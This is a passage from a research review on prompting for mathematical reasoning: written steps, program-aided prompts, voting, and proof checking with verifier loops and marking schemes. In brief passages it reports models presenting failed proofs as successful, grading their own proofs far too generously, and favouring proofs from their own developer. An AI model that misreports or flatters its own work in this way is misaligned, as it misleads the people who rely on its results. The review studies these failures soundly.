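In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned. These comparisons also covered another mathematics contest and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The difference remained in all nine comparisons when Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes failed at least twice. This restriction matters because a model that reasons fails on fewer problems, and these may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer.

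Voting should help less when errors are more clustered. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%, leaving fewer problems that a vote could get wrong. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four, about a quarter of the possible improvement in both groups.

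*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compared prompts on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, using a competition of 50 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. The model could run Python and made up to eight attempts per problem, stopping early if four agreed. The ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step work with planning and checking.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
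|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Work backwards | 39 |
| Write equations first | 39 |
| Write code first | 37.7 (average of 3 runs) |
| Try small cases first | 37 |
| Classify the problem first | 36 |
| Five ordinary, one each of backwards, small cases and classify | 40 |
| Two each of ordinary, backwards, small cases and classify | 38 |

None of the special prompts reliably beat the ordinary one. The code-first prompt solved 41 problems in its first run, the best result among them, but only 38 and 34 in the next two. Scores from the ordinary prompt ranged from 34 to 42, and most of the alternatives ran only once, so the experiment can't detect a gain or loss of a point or two, though a large gain is unlikely. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by about eight problems.

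Nitarach had hoped that a mixture of prompts would make the attempts fail in different ways. The paper concludes that random sampling already does this, citing a correlation between attempts that was negative on all 19 problems where it could be calculated. But for N attempts, the paper's formula always gives −1/(N − 1) when some attempts are right and others wrong, so the estimate cannot show whether errors were correlated. Althoubi's results suggest that a reasoning model's errors often are.

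The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b include the correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems. Nitarach attributes the gap between this and the voting scores to correct answers that lose the vote. Part of the gap must also come from the difference in attempts, since the hosts' figure uses 20 and the voting scores use 8.

### Problems with no short answer

Wang and colleagues noted that voting could work for open-ended text, given a good way to measure whether two texts agree. For proofs, a person or program has to choose one of the attempts instead, and this can change which prompt is best.

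Suppose that a perfect checker tests every attempt, as a computer proof checker can when the model writes a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem. One correct attempt is then enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If prompt A solves a problem on 40% of attempts and prompt B on 45%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78.4% of the time with A and 83.4% with B. The prompt with the higher success rate on a single attempt at a problem stays ahead for any number of attempts. With voting, B would lose its lead because its failures all give the same wrong answer, but here the checker rejects every copy of that answer.

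Proofs in ordinary language are usually checked by another model, which makes mistakes. If the checker accepts a particular flawed argument, that argument is more likely to appear as the number of attempts grows, and a prompt that often produces it may lose its advantage.

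## Which kinds of problem gain from written steps

Written steps help most on problems that need a chain of exact operations, as in mathematics and formal logic, and change little on questions of everyday knowledge. The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., September 2024), which compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, both in other researchers' results and in new experiments. The models are now old, but the pattern helps explain why some prompts ask for a computer program instead of an explanation.

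### Published results and new runs

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. In 110 of them, they found 1,218 comparisons of prompts with and without written steps on the same model and data. Steps raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

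Published results reflect what researchers chose to test, and papers differ in how strictly they force a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests with 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 datasets, and checked that the direct replies gave the answer almost immediately.

| Type of question | Direct answer | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
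| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Informal reasoning about texts | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The mathematics row probably understates the gain. It averages four datasets, and one of them, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models averaged about 24% on GPQA both with and without steps. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the setup. On the other three datasets (GSM8K, MATH, and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers), written steps raised the average by about 37 points, from 22.3% to 59.1%.

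### Questions with an equals sign

Written steps also helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU Pro. To find out which questions accounted for the gain, Sprague and colleagues checked whether the question or the model's step-by-step solution contained an equals sign.

Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. About a tenth of the questions had an equals sign, and they accounted for 2.4 of those points. Accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and by 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, 44% of the questions had an equals sign, and they accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points gained. Some of these questions came from subjects that don't look mathematical. For Llama 3.1, business questions were among those that gained most, because many of them involve calculations.

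The paper's summary attributes "as much as 95%" of the MMLU gain to questions with an equals sign. This figure matches Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points. Across the 14 models, the share ranged from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro the median was 89%, so the finding is better supported there.

A user can't apply the test before deciding whether to ask for steps, because it checks for the sign in the finished solution as well as in the question. It does show that steps help mainly when the model ends up writing equations.

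### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of the work the steps improve. They split a solution into planning, which turns the question into a formal set of operations, and execution, which carries the operations out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counted 48 people at an event, but her count was 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution gives 40.

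In the experiment, the model first wrote its plan as a Python program. It then either answered at once, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter to run. The table compares these methods with the two ordinary prompts, and all the prompts included worked examples. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with one number in each question replaced by a random number of up to seven digits.

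| Method | GSM8K: Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K: Llama 3.1 70B | GSM8K: GPT-4o mini | Hard: Llama 3.1 8B | Hard: Llama 3.1 70B | Hard: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 12.8% | 12.3% |
| Plan, then answer at once | 19.6% | 42.2% | 39.3% | 5.5% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then steps | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 32.4% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Steps only | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 32.4% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
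| Plan, then Python | 80.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 57.9% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

Writing only a plan added at most 6.5 points over answering directly. Most of the gain came when the model could also write down intermediate results. This fits the limit that a fixed number of layers puts on how many steps a model can do in sequence, because a plan lists the operations without carrying them out.

If steps mainly help a model to calculate, a tool that calculates perfectly should help more. Sprague and colleagues call written steps "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such tools. The table supports this only for large numbers. On GSM8K-Hard, Python beat written steps by 18 to 26 points. On ordinary GSM8K, these three models did slightly better with steps, because the sums are easy and a program adds its own chances of error. Even with Python, which handles large numbers exactly, GPT-4o mini scored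 20 points lower on GSM8K-Hard than on GSM8K. The random numbers in GSM8K-Hard may turn some of the stories into nonsense, which makes their solutions harder to plan.

A tool also works only if the model gives it input it can run. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, the researchers had models translate each problem for an automated theorem prover. A quarter of GPT-4o mini's translations failed to run, and its accuracy was 62.6% with the prover, compared with 70.4% with written steps. On an easier set of logic problems, where fewer than a tenth of its translations failed, the prover raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 90.7%.

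### Prompts that ask for a program

Two papers from November 2022 had already used this division of labor in prompts. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave the model worked examples whose solutions are short programs. For a question about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names, multiplies the last two and subtracts the result from the first. Python runs the program and returns 8.

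With OpenAI's Codex, this method scored 72.0% on GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for written steps and 19.7% for a direct answer. On GSM8K-Hard, which Gao and colleagues built for this study by changing the numbers in GSM8K problems, the scores were 61.2%, 23.1% and 5.0% respectively. They compared 25 of the step-by-step solutions with those for the original problems, and the reasoning was almost identical in 16 cases. The model had usually understood the problem and then miscalculated.

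They also had Codex write the program and state its result without an interpreter. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from running the code.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed nearly the same method. They point out that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. A program can do the same additions in a loop of two or three lines.

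Their results across problem types fit this argument. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, programs helped most with equations, repeated operations, symbolic manipulation and counting combinations. They made little difference to ordinary arithmetic, probability or geometry. AQuA has only 253 test questions, so there are few of each type. The gains were larger on questions about company accounts, where the numbers often run into millions. On FinQA, a set of such questions, Codex's accuracy rose from 40.4% with written steps to 64.5% with programs, and GPT-4's from 58.2% to 74.0%.

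The model also has to be able to write the program well. When Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive variable names such as "interest_rate" with single letters, Codex's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. Asking for one equation instead of a multi-line program reduced it to 45.8%. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in ordinary step-by-step solutions raised their accuracy by only about two percentage points, so programs seem to help with more than arithmetic errors, perhaps because they make the model state each quantity precisely.

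A Python interpreter can't correct a wrong plan. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back. The step-by-step solution subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them, giving 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 when the correct answer is 74. The arithmetic is right, so Python would also have given 62. Chen and colleagues read 198 failures on another set of financial questions and found wrong input values, wrong logic or both in 95% of them. In the other 5%, they judged the program's answer correct.

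Recent models also have less trouble with calculation, since GPT-5.5 solves nearly all of the generated arithmetic expressions directly. The 2026 tests of Formula-One Prompting are consistent with this shift, as code did better than written steps on finance questions but worse on olympiad problems.

### 28,000 school problems by topic

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Vats, Min and colleagues, gives a much finer breakdown by topic. It appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on prompting in September 2026. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 500 computer-generated problems from each of the 56 subtopics in the Google DeepMind Mathematics Dataset.

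The "meta-prompt" forces a direct answer. It tells the model to solve the problem "internally", return only the answer, and follow seven formatting rules. The step-by-step prompt has similar rules but has the model write its reasoning first. It scored 39.0% overall, compared with 28.8% for the meta-prompt.

| Domain | Subtopics | Answer only | Step by step | Subtopics at 0% with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
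| Algebra | 8 | 15.3% | 48.4% | 1 |
| Measurement | 2 | 36.9% | 66.7% | 0 |
| Polynomials | 8 | 12.4% | 30.7% | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 9 | 35.0% | 49.3% | 0 |
| Numbers | 17 | 33.1% | 46.8% | 6 |
| Probability | 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0 |
| Calculus | 2 | 15.9% | 15.1% | 0 |
| Comparison | 8 | 50.4% | 17.9% | 2 |

GPT-4o scored 0% on 13 subtopics, most likely because the scoring program rejected correct answers over their form. Vats and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can interfere with judgements such as whether a number is prime, and that sorting may need "holistic" processing, but this almost certainly doesn't explain the zeros. Nine of the subtopics ask for a list or an algebraic expression. The other four ask for "True" or "False", where random guessing would get about half the questions right, so GPT-4o could have missed all 2,000 only by working out the answers and giving the opposite.

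The study's follow-up tests support this. They covered six subtopics, apparently with 50 problems each, since every score is an even percentage. When the prompt allowed full reasoning, GPT-4o scored 76% on one type of sorting problem and 50% on formulas for sequences, compared with 0% on both with the step-by-step prompt in the main run.

Without the 13 subtopics, the step-by-step prompt scored 50.8% and the answer-only prompt 28.3%, a gap more than twice as large as the published one. Some of the remaining scores may also be too low, particularly where the answer is a formula, as in calculus.

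The most useful comparison is between subtopics that test the same skill in two forms. In the composed form, the model first has to solve another small problem to get one of the numbers in the question.

| Skill | Single, answer only | Single, with steps | Composed, answer only | Composed, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding a number | 93.2% | 84.6% | 16.8% | 86.4% |
| Finding the digit in a given place | 69.2% | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.4% |
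| Remainder after division | 28.8% | 73.2% | 8.2% | 87.2% |
| Greatest common divisor | 34.4% | 65.2% | 18.4% | 81.0% |
| Least common multiple | 20.8% | 42.4% | 9.2% | 51.4% |

GPT-4o could round a number without written steps, and adding them made it slightly less accurate. When it had to find the number first, its accuracy without steps fell by 76 points, and steps recovered nearly all of that loss. For all five skills, steps helped more in composed problems than when the skill was tested alone, which suggests that the number of operations in sequence matters more than the topic.

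On simplifying square roots, GPT-4o scored 42% without formatting rules and 4% with simple ones. The simplest explanation is that it wrote out its work when no rules applied and gave only an answer when they did, though Vats and colleagues argue that the rules harm the model through a kind of "format anxiety". The scores closely match those from a separate test in which the prompt either allowed reasoning (48% to 52%) or banned it (2%), and the pattern is similar for four of the other five subtopics. Brief reasoning helped almost as much as full reasoning. Across the six subtopics, accuracy averaged 16% without reasoning, 50% with brief reasoning and 53% with full reasoning.

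The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o needed written steps for problems with several operations, but it doesn't reliably show on which topics written steps lower accuracy. It also can't show whether either result holds for a reasoning model. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on competition problems without any written reasoning, which suggests that many of these school exercises would no longer need steps.

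### Choosing a strategy for each problem

If the best prompt depends on the problem, a model might do better by choosing its strategy each time. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, using two sets of logic puzzles. TruthQuest has 2,400 puzzles in which three to six people make statements about one another, and the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles that ask who lives in which house, with which pet and so on.

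The prompts covered four strategies. Supposition following assumes that one person is truthful and looks for a contradiction. Chain construction derives each conclusion from the one before. The compound strategy combines several relations into intermediate conclusions, and concatenation merges statements into one.

The prompts did change how the models reasoned. Microsoft's Phi-4 used chain construction in 61 of 100 solutions when told to and in 12 without an instruction. Accuracy hardly moved:

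| Prompt | ZebraLogic: Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic: Phi-4 | TruthQuest: small DeepSeek-R1 | TruthQuest: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 32.0% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 47.2% |
| Supposition following | 31.3% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 45.1% |
| Chain construction | 32.0% | 25.1% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Compound | 31.0% | 27.0% | 61.4% | 47.1% |
| Concatenation | 31.9% | 25.2% | 63.0% | 47.4% |
| At least one strategy correct | 36.4% | 37.7% | 90.1% | 82.9% |

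Average scores can hide how a strategy's effect varies with difficulty. On the smaller ZebraLogic puzzles, Phi-4 scored 58.6% with no strategy and between 62.9% and 65.3% with one. On the larger puzzles, every strategy lowered its accuracy, and chain construction reduced it from 15.1% to 9.4%. A fixed procedure may help a model stay organized on a short puzzle but hinder it on a long one. However, Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern.

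Zhang and colleagues use the last row of the table to argue for choosing a strategy for each problem. Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the TruthQuest puzzles with at least one of its four strategies, 34 points more than with the best single strategy. The researchers conclude that the strategies have complementary strengths, which a good selector could exploit.

Luck also raises the scores in that row, because a puzzle counts as solved if any of the model's four attempts is right. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so four runs of the same prompt would also solve more puzzles than one. If Phi-4's four attempts were independent, with the success rates in the table, at least one would be right 92% of the time. The measured rate is lower, at 82.9%, so it can be explained without assuming that some strategies suit particular puzzles. Lucky guesses are also more likely on the smallest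 TruthQuest puzzles, which have only eight possible answers.

The same problem affects the methods Zhang and colleagues used to pick among the four answers without an answer key. For Phi-4 on TruthQuest, a majority vote reached 54.9%, and breaking ties by the model's own probabilities reached 57.3%. For the small DeepSeek-R1 model, choosing the answer whose reasoning the model rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy from 63.4% to 74.1%. Each of these methods uses four solutions, but Zhang and colleagues compare them with prompts they ran only once. A fair control would sample the no-strategy prompt four times and apply the same selection.

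Nitarach's olympiad experiment had a control of this kind and found no clear benefit from mixing prompts, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. To show that a strategy suits certain problems, a study would have to run each strategy many times on each problem, use some of the runs to pick the better strategy, and check that it still does better in the rest.

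## Proofs: what instructions change when every step is graded

Most of the experiments so far measured final-answer accuracy, which can hide bad reasoning and doesn't apply to proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experts checked model solutions with correct final answers. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer about equally often, but when a solution also needed a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

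### How experts graded 5,000 proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models from 2025, covering 1,010 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their country's selection, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. They passed any proof that would have earned at least five of the seven olympiad points, so they allowed small calculation errors. They failed proofs that called a step trivial, unless they could see at once why the step held.

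Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%, a low error rate for such work.

The comparison of answers with proofs used 112 problems from four 2025 contests, including the AIME. Invalid proofs were most common in geometry and on harder problems. Some errors are easy to miss. In one inequality problem, DeepSeek-R1 correctly showed that a sum is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3. The second fact makes 3 − S/3 at most 2, which gives no useful lower bound for the sum, but the model reversed this inequality and concluded that the sum is at least 2.

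The prompt told the models to explain every step, skip no calculations and use only well-known theorems. It also told them to state clearly when they could not justify a step. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included an admission of failure, and o3 wrote all but five of those. For the other models, the instruction to admit gaps seems to have had almost no effect.

### The USAMO in 2025

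Several of the same researchers had run a smaller test in March 2025, reported in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). They graded the first models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training. They later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts scored each solution out of seven. The organisers publish no marking scheme, so the team wrote its own from solutions on a mathematics forum.

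Three models also graded the proofs, with the marking scheme and a correct solution in the prompt. The table gives average totals out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
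| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Seven of the eleven models earned less than 5% of the points from human graders. Three of the four best models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out after the problems were public.

The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified leap. o3-mini often called a step trivial when the proof depended on it. Models also generalized patterns from a few small cases, and many repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Some habits probably came from training on final answers. For example, QwQ correctly worked out in one problem that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave only 2 as its boxed answer.

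Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. Models used as judges also graded too generously. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human judges did. o4-mini came closer to the human scores but favored proofs by OpenAI's models.

### Telling a model to draft, check and justify

If models fail by skipping steps and claiming too much, a prompt might tell them not to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tried this on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. They found four main kinds of error: steps that break the rules of logic, assumptions that the problem doesn't grant, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. They then wrote three prompts aimed at some of these:

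- **Draft and check.** The model writes a draft, checks the logic of each step, corrects any flawed step, and repeats this until it believes the proof is free of errors.
- **Rigor.** The model must justify every step without appealing to intuition, diagrams or the word "obvious", and must prove any non-trivial theorem it uses.
- **Both.** This prompt combines the two sets of instructions.

The baseline was a free-form prompt containing only the problem. All three models were reasoning models from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs.

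| Prompt | Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 24.5% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| Draft and check | 24.0% | 24.5% | 36.0% |
| Rigor | 28.0% | 20.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 29.0% | 23.5% | 37.5% |

Five of the nine changes are gains and four are losses. The average is a gain of 0.9 points, or fewer than two extra proofs out of 200. Each model tried each problem once per prompt, so chance alone could easily move a score by three or four points. Guo and colleagues took the best-scoring prompt at each school level and combined the results, which raised DeepSeek-R1 to 42.0%. Choosing the highest of four noisy scores raises the total even if all four prompts work equally well, so this increase doesn't by itself show the untapped potential they see in it.

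The choice of judge changed the pass rate far more than any instruction did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 37.0% of DeepSeek-R1's proofs, DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.5% of its own, and a newer Doubao model passed 65.5%.

Guo and colleagues used Gemini as the grader because its verdicts agreed well with those of human graders on 240 proofs. When it disagreed with them, it was usually too strict, and it could reject a proof for using an unfamiliar theorem even when the theorem was true and correctly applied. The instruction to prove such theorems was therefore partly advice for satisfying this grader, but DeepSeek-R1 still scored 4.5 points lower with it.

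### A loop of solving and checking

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a six-step procedure that moves checking from the solver's prompt into separate calls to the same model.

1. **Solve.** The model writes a solution under instructions that stress rigor.
2. **Improve.** It reviews that solution and continues the work.
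3. **Verify.** A new prompt has the model act as a grader and write a report of every fault it finds.
4. **Review the report.** This optional step removes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the solution using the report, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** A solution passes only if the verifier approves it five times. If serious faults persist, the procedure rejects it.

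The solver prompt counts a right answer with flawed reasoning as a failure. It tells the model not to guess and, if it can't finish, to present only partial results that it can prove, such as a key lemma or one complete case. The reply first states whether the solution is complete and sketches the method, then gives the full proof.

The verifier prompt tells the model to find faults without repairing them, and to sort them into two types. A critical error, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, breaks the argument. The verifier then ignores everything that depends on this step but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. Here the verifier assumes the conclusion is true and checks the rest of the proof.

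The solver prompt contains no mathematical hints, so the model has to find a method for each problem itself.

The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, or 36 of 42 points, although five complete solutions earn 35. Their baseline comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. MathArena sampled 32 solutions per problem, had the model pick the most promising, and gave that one to human graders. In that test, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

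Rigor instructions alone don't explain the difference. Huang and Yang read a random selection of solutions from the first step, which already had these instructions, and found their quality "pretty low". One reason they give is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per reply and nearly always used them all in the first step. Each further call resets the limit, so the extra thinking in the second step may help as much as the request to review.

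The comparison also doesn't hold computation equal. A solution that passes without correction takes at least seven calls, and Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem when necessary. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and choose one. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by a verdict or score for each proof raised this to 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. Some of the loop's advantage could therefore come from selecting better among similar attempts.

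MathArena later tested the loop itself on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code was public. The loop scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. This is better evidence than the IMO result because an outside group ran and graded the test.

These gains don't conflict with the 2023 finding that self-review lowers accuracy on school problems. Most first attempts at the IMO problems failed, so there were few correct solutions that self-review could make wrong.

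### Putting the marking scheme in the prompt

A prompt can also include the rules for grading the proof. DeepSeek did this with a model that it trained for proofs and described in November 2025, in Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The prompt contains this scheme:

| Score | Solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completely correct, with every step clearly shown |
| 0.5 | Generally correct, with minor errors or omitted details |
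| 0 | Fatal errors, severe omissions, or a failure to address the problem |

A solution that cites a paper must also prove the result it cites. The prompt tells the model to grade its own work by this scheme, fix the faults it finds, and then reply with the solution, an evaluation of its doubtful steps, and a score. It also says that the worst possible reply is a wrong solution presented as correct, and warns the model that it will be penalized for cheating.

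Instructing a model to grade its own proof did not work on its own. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one reply, a model without special training tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the model to judge proofs.

The team first trained a verifier to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward was higher the closer its score came to theirs. A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so the team added a check on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

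The model that writes proofs then learned from this verifier. Provided that its reply follows the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z measures how accurate and well founded the model's assessment of its own proof is. For a proof that is either fully right or fully wrong, and an assessment with no invented faults, the rewards are:

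| | Model scores itself 1 | Model scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is right | 1 | 0.76 |
| Proof is wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

If the proof is right with probability p, a self-score of 1 earns p on average and a self-score of 0 earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1 only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Under the reward in *FABSVer*, a model did better by approving its solution whenever that solution had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

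With this training and a lot of computation, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The search started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 separate analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It could run for up to 16 rounds.

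The main results don't include the same prompt on an untrained model, so they can't show what the marking scheme contributes. Training clearly improved the model's judgement of its own proofs, but the IMO result alone doesn't show that such training is necessary, because Huang and Yang also solved five of six problems using general-purpose models with no training of their own. Shao and colleagues compared single attempts by their model, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, and their model did best in every area of mathematics. But their own verifier was the judge, and the model had been trained to write proofs that this verifier approves.

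### How far to trust a model as grader

All of these methods depend on a model that can recognise a bad proof. The results above vary widely on how well models do this, partly because some models grade much better than others. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5's grades matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, nearly the rate at which two human judges agreed with each other, while GPT-4.1's matched on 61.4%.

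Of the four models compared, all except Qwen3-235B were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 79.4% of its own proofs and 91.6% of o3's, while o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own and 85.9% of Gemini's. This is a reason to give the verifier prompt to a different model. Huang and Yang's loop uses the same model to write and verify proofs.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether models can find the faulty step. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps, and marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. They found 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions, because one wrong step makes a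 proof wrong.

A useful verifier has to approve correct steps and catch wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues report the arithmetic mean a and harmonic mean h of the rates at which a verifier does each, so the two rates can be calculated as a ± √(a(a − h)). The larger rate is the share of correct steps approved, since weak verifiers approve nearly everything.

| Verifier | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught |
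|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

With a verifier like GPT-4.1, a loop of checking and correcting would have almost nothing to correct.

Pandit and colleagues also found that models judge a larger share of their own steps correctly than they write correctly, and took this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier that approved every step would score exactly as high as the solver, so a higher score shows only that the verifier is right more often than wrong when it rejects a step.

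Asking the verifier for a verdict on every step, rather than only for the first wrong step, helped some models more than others. GPT-5's average of the two rates for finding the first error rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5% to 66.1%, but several weaker models caught fewer errors or gained little. Longer thinking helped more reliably than repeated quick judgements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B improved a great deal at its highest thinking setting, but a majority vote over as many as 16 of its quick judgements was barely better than a single judgement.

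Huang and Yang's rule of five approvals uses repetition differently, because a single objection blocks the proof. If the checks were independent, a verifier that misses a certain flaw one time in five would miss it in all five checks only once in 3,125 times. But the rule also blocks correct proofs. A verifier that approves a correct proof 90% of the time would approve it five times in a row only 59% of the time. And if the verifier misses a flaw because it can't assess the step, more checks won't help.

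### Checking a proof in pieces

A long proof may be hard to check simply because the verifier has to keep track of so much at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as a set of short modules before checking it. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language. The model checks each module separately, assuming the results that module cites are proved. Another model call collects the objections and discards trivial ones.

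One example is a flawed solution to an IMO 2024 problem. An early step proves that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since a set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten proof puts the earlier result next to the lemma that uses it, and the verifier caught the mismatch.

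On the Hard2Verify proofs, Barkallah and colleagues ran eight checks with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any check flagged it. Both the new method and an ordinary verifier prompt caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the new method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Repetition helps here, unlike in the majority votes, because only one check has to flag a wrong step.

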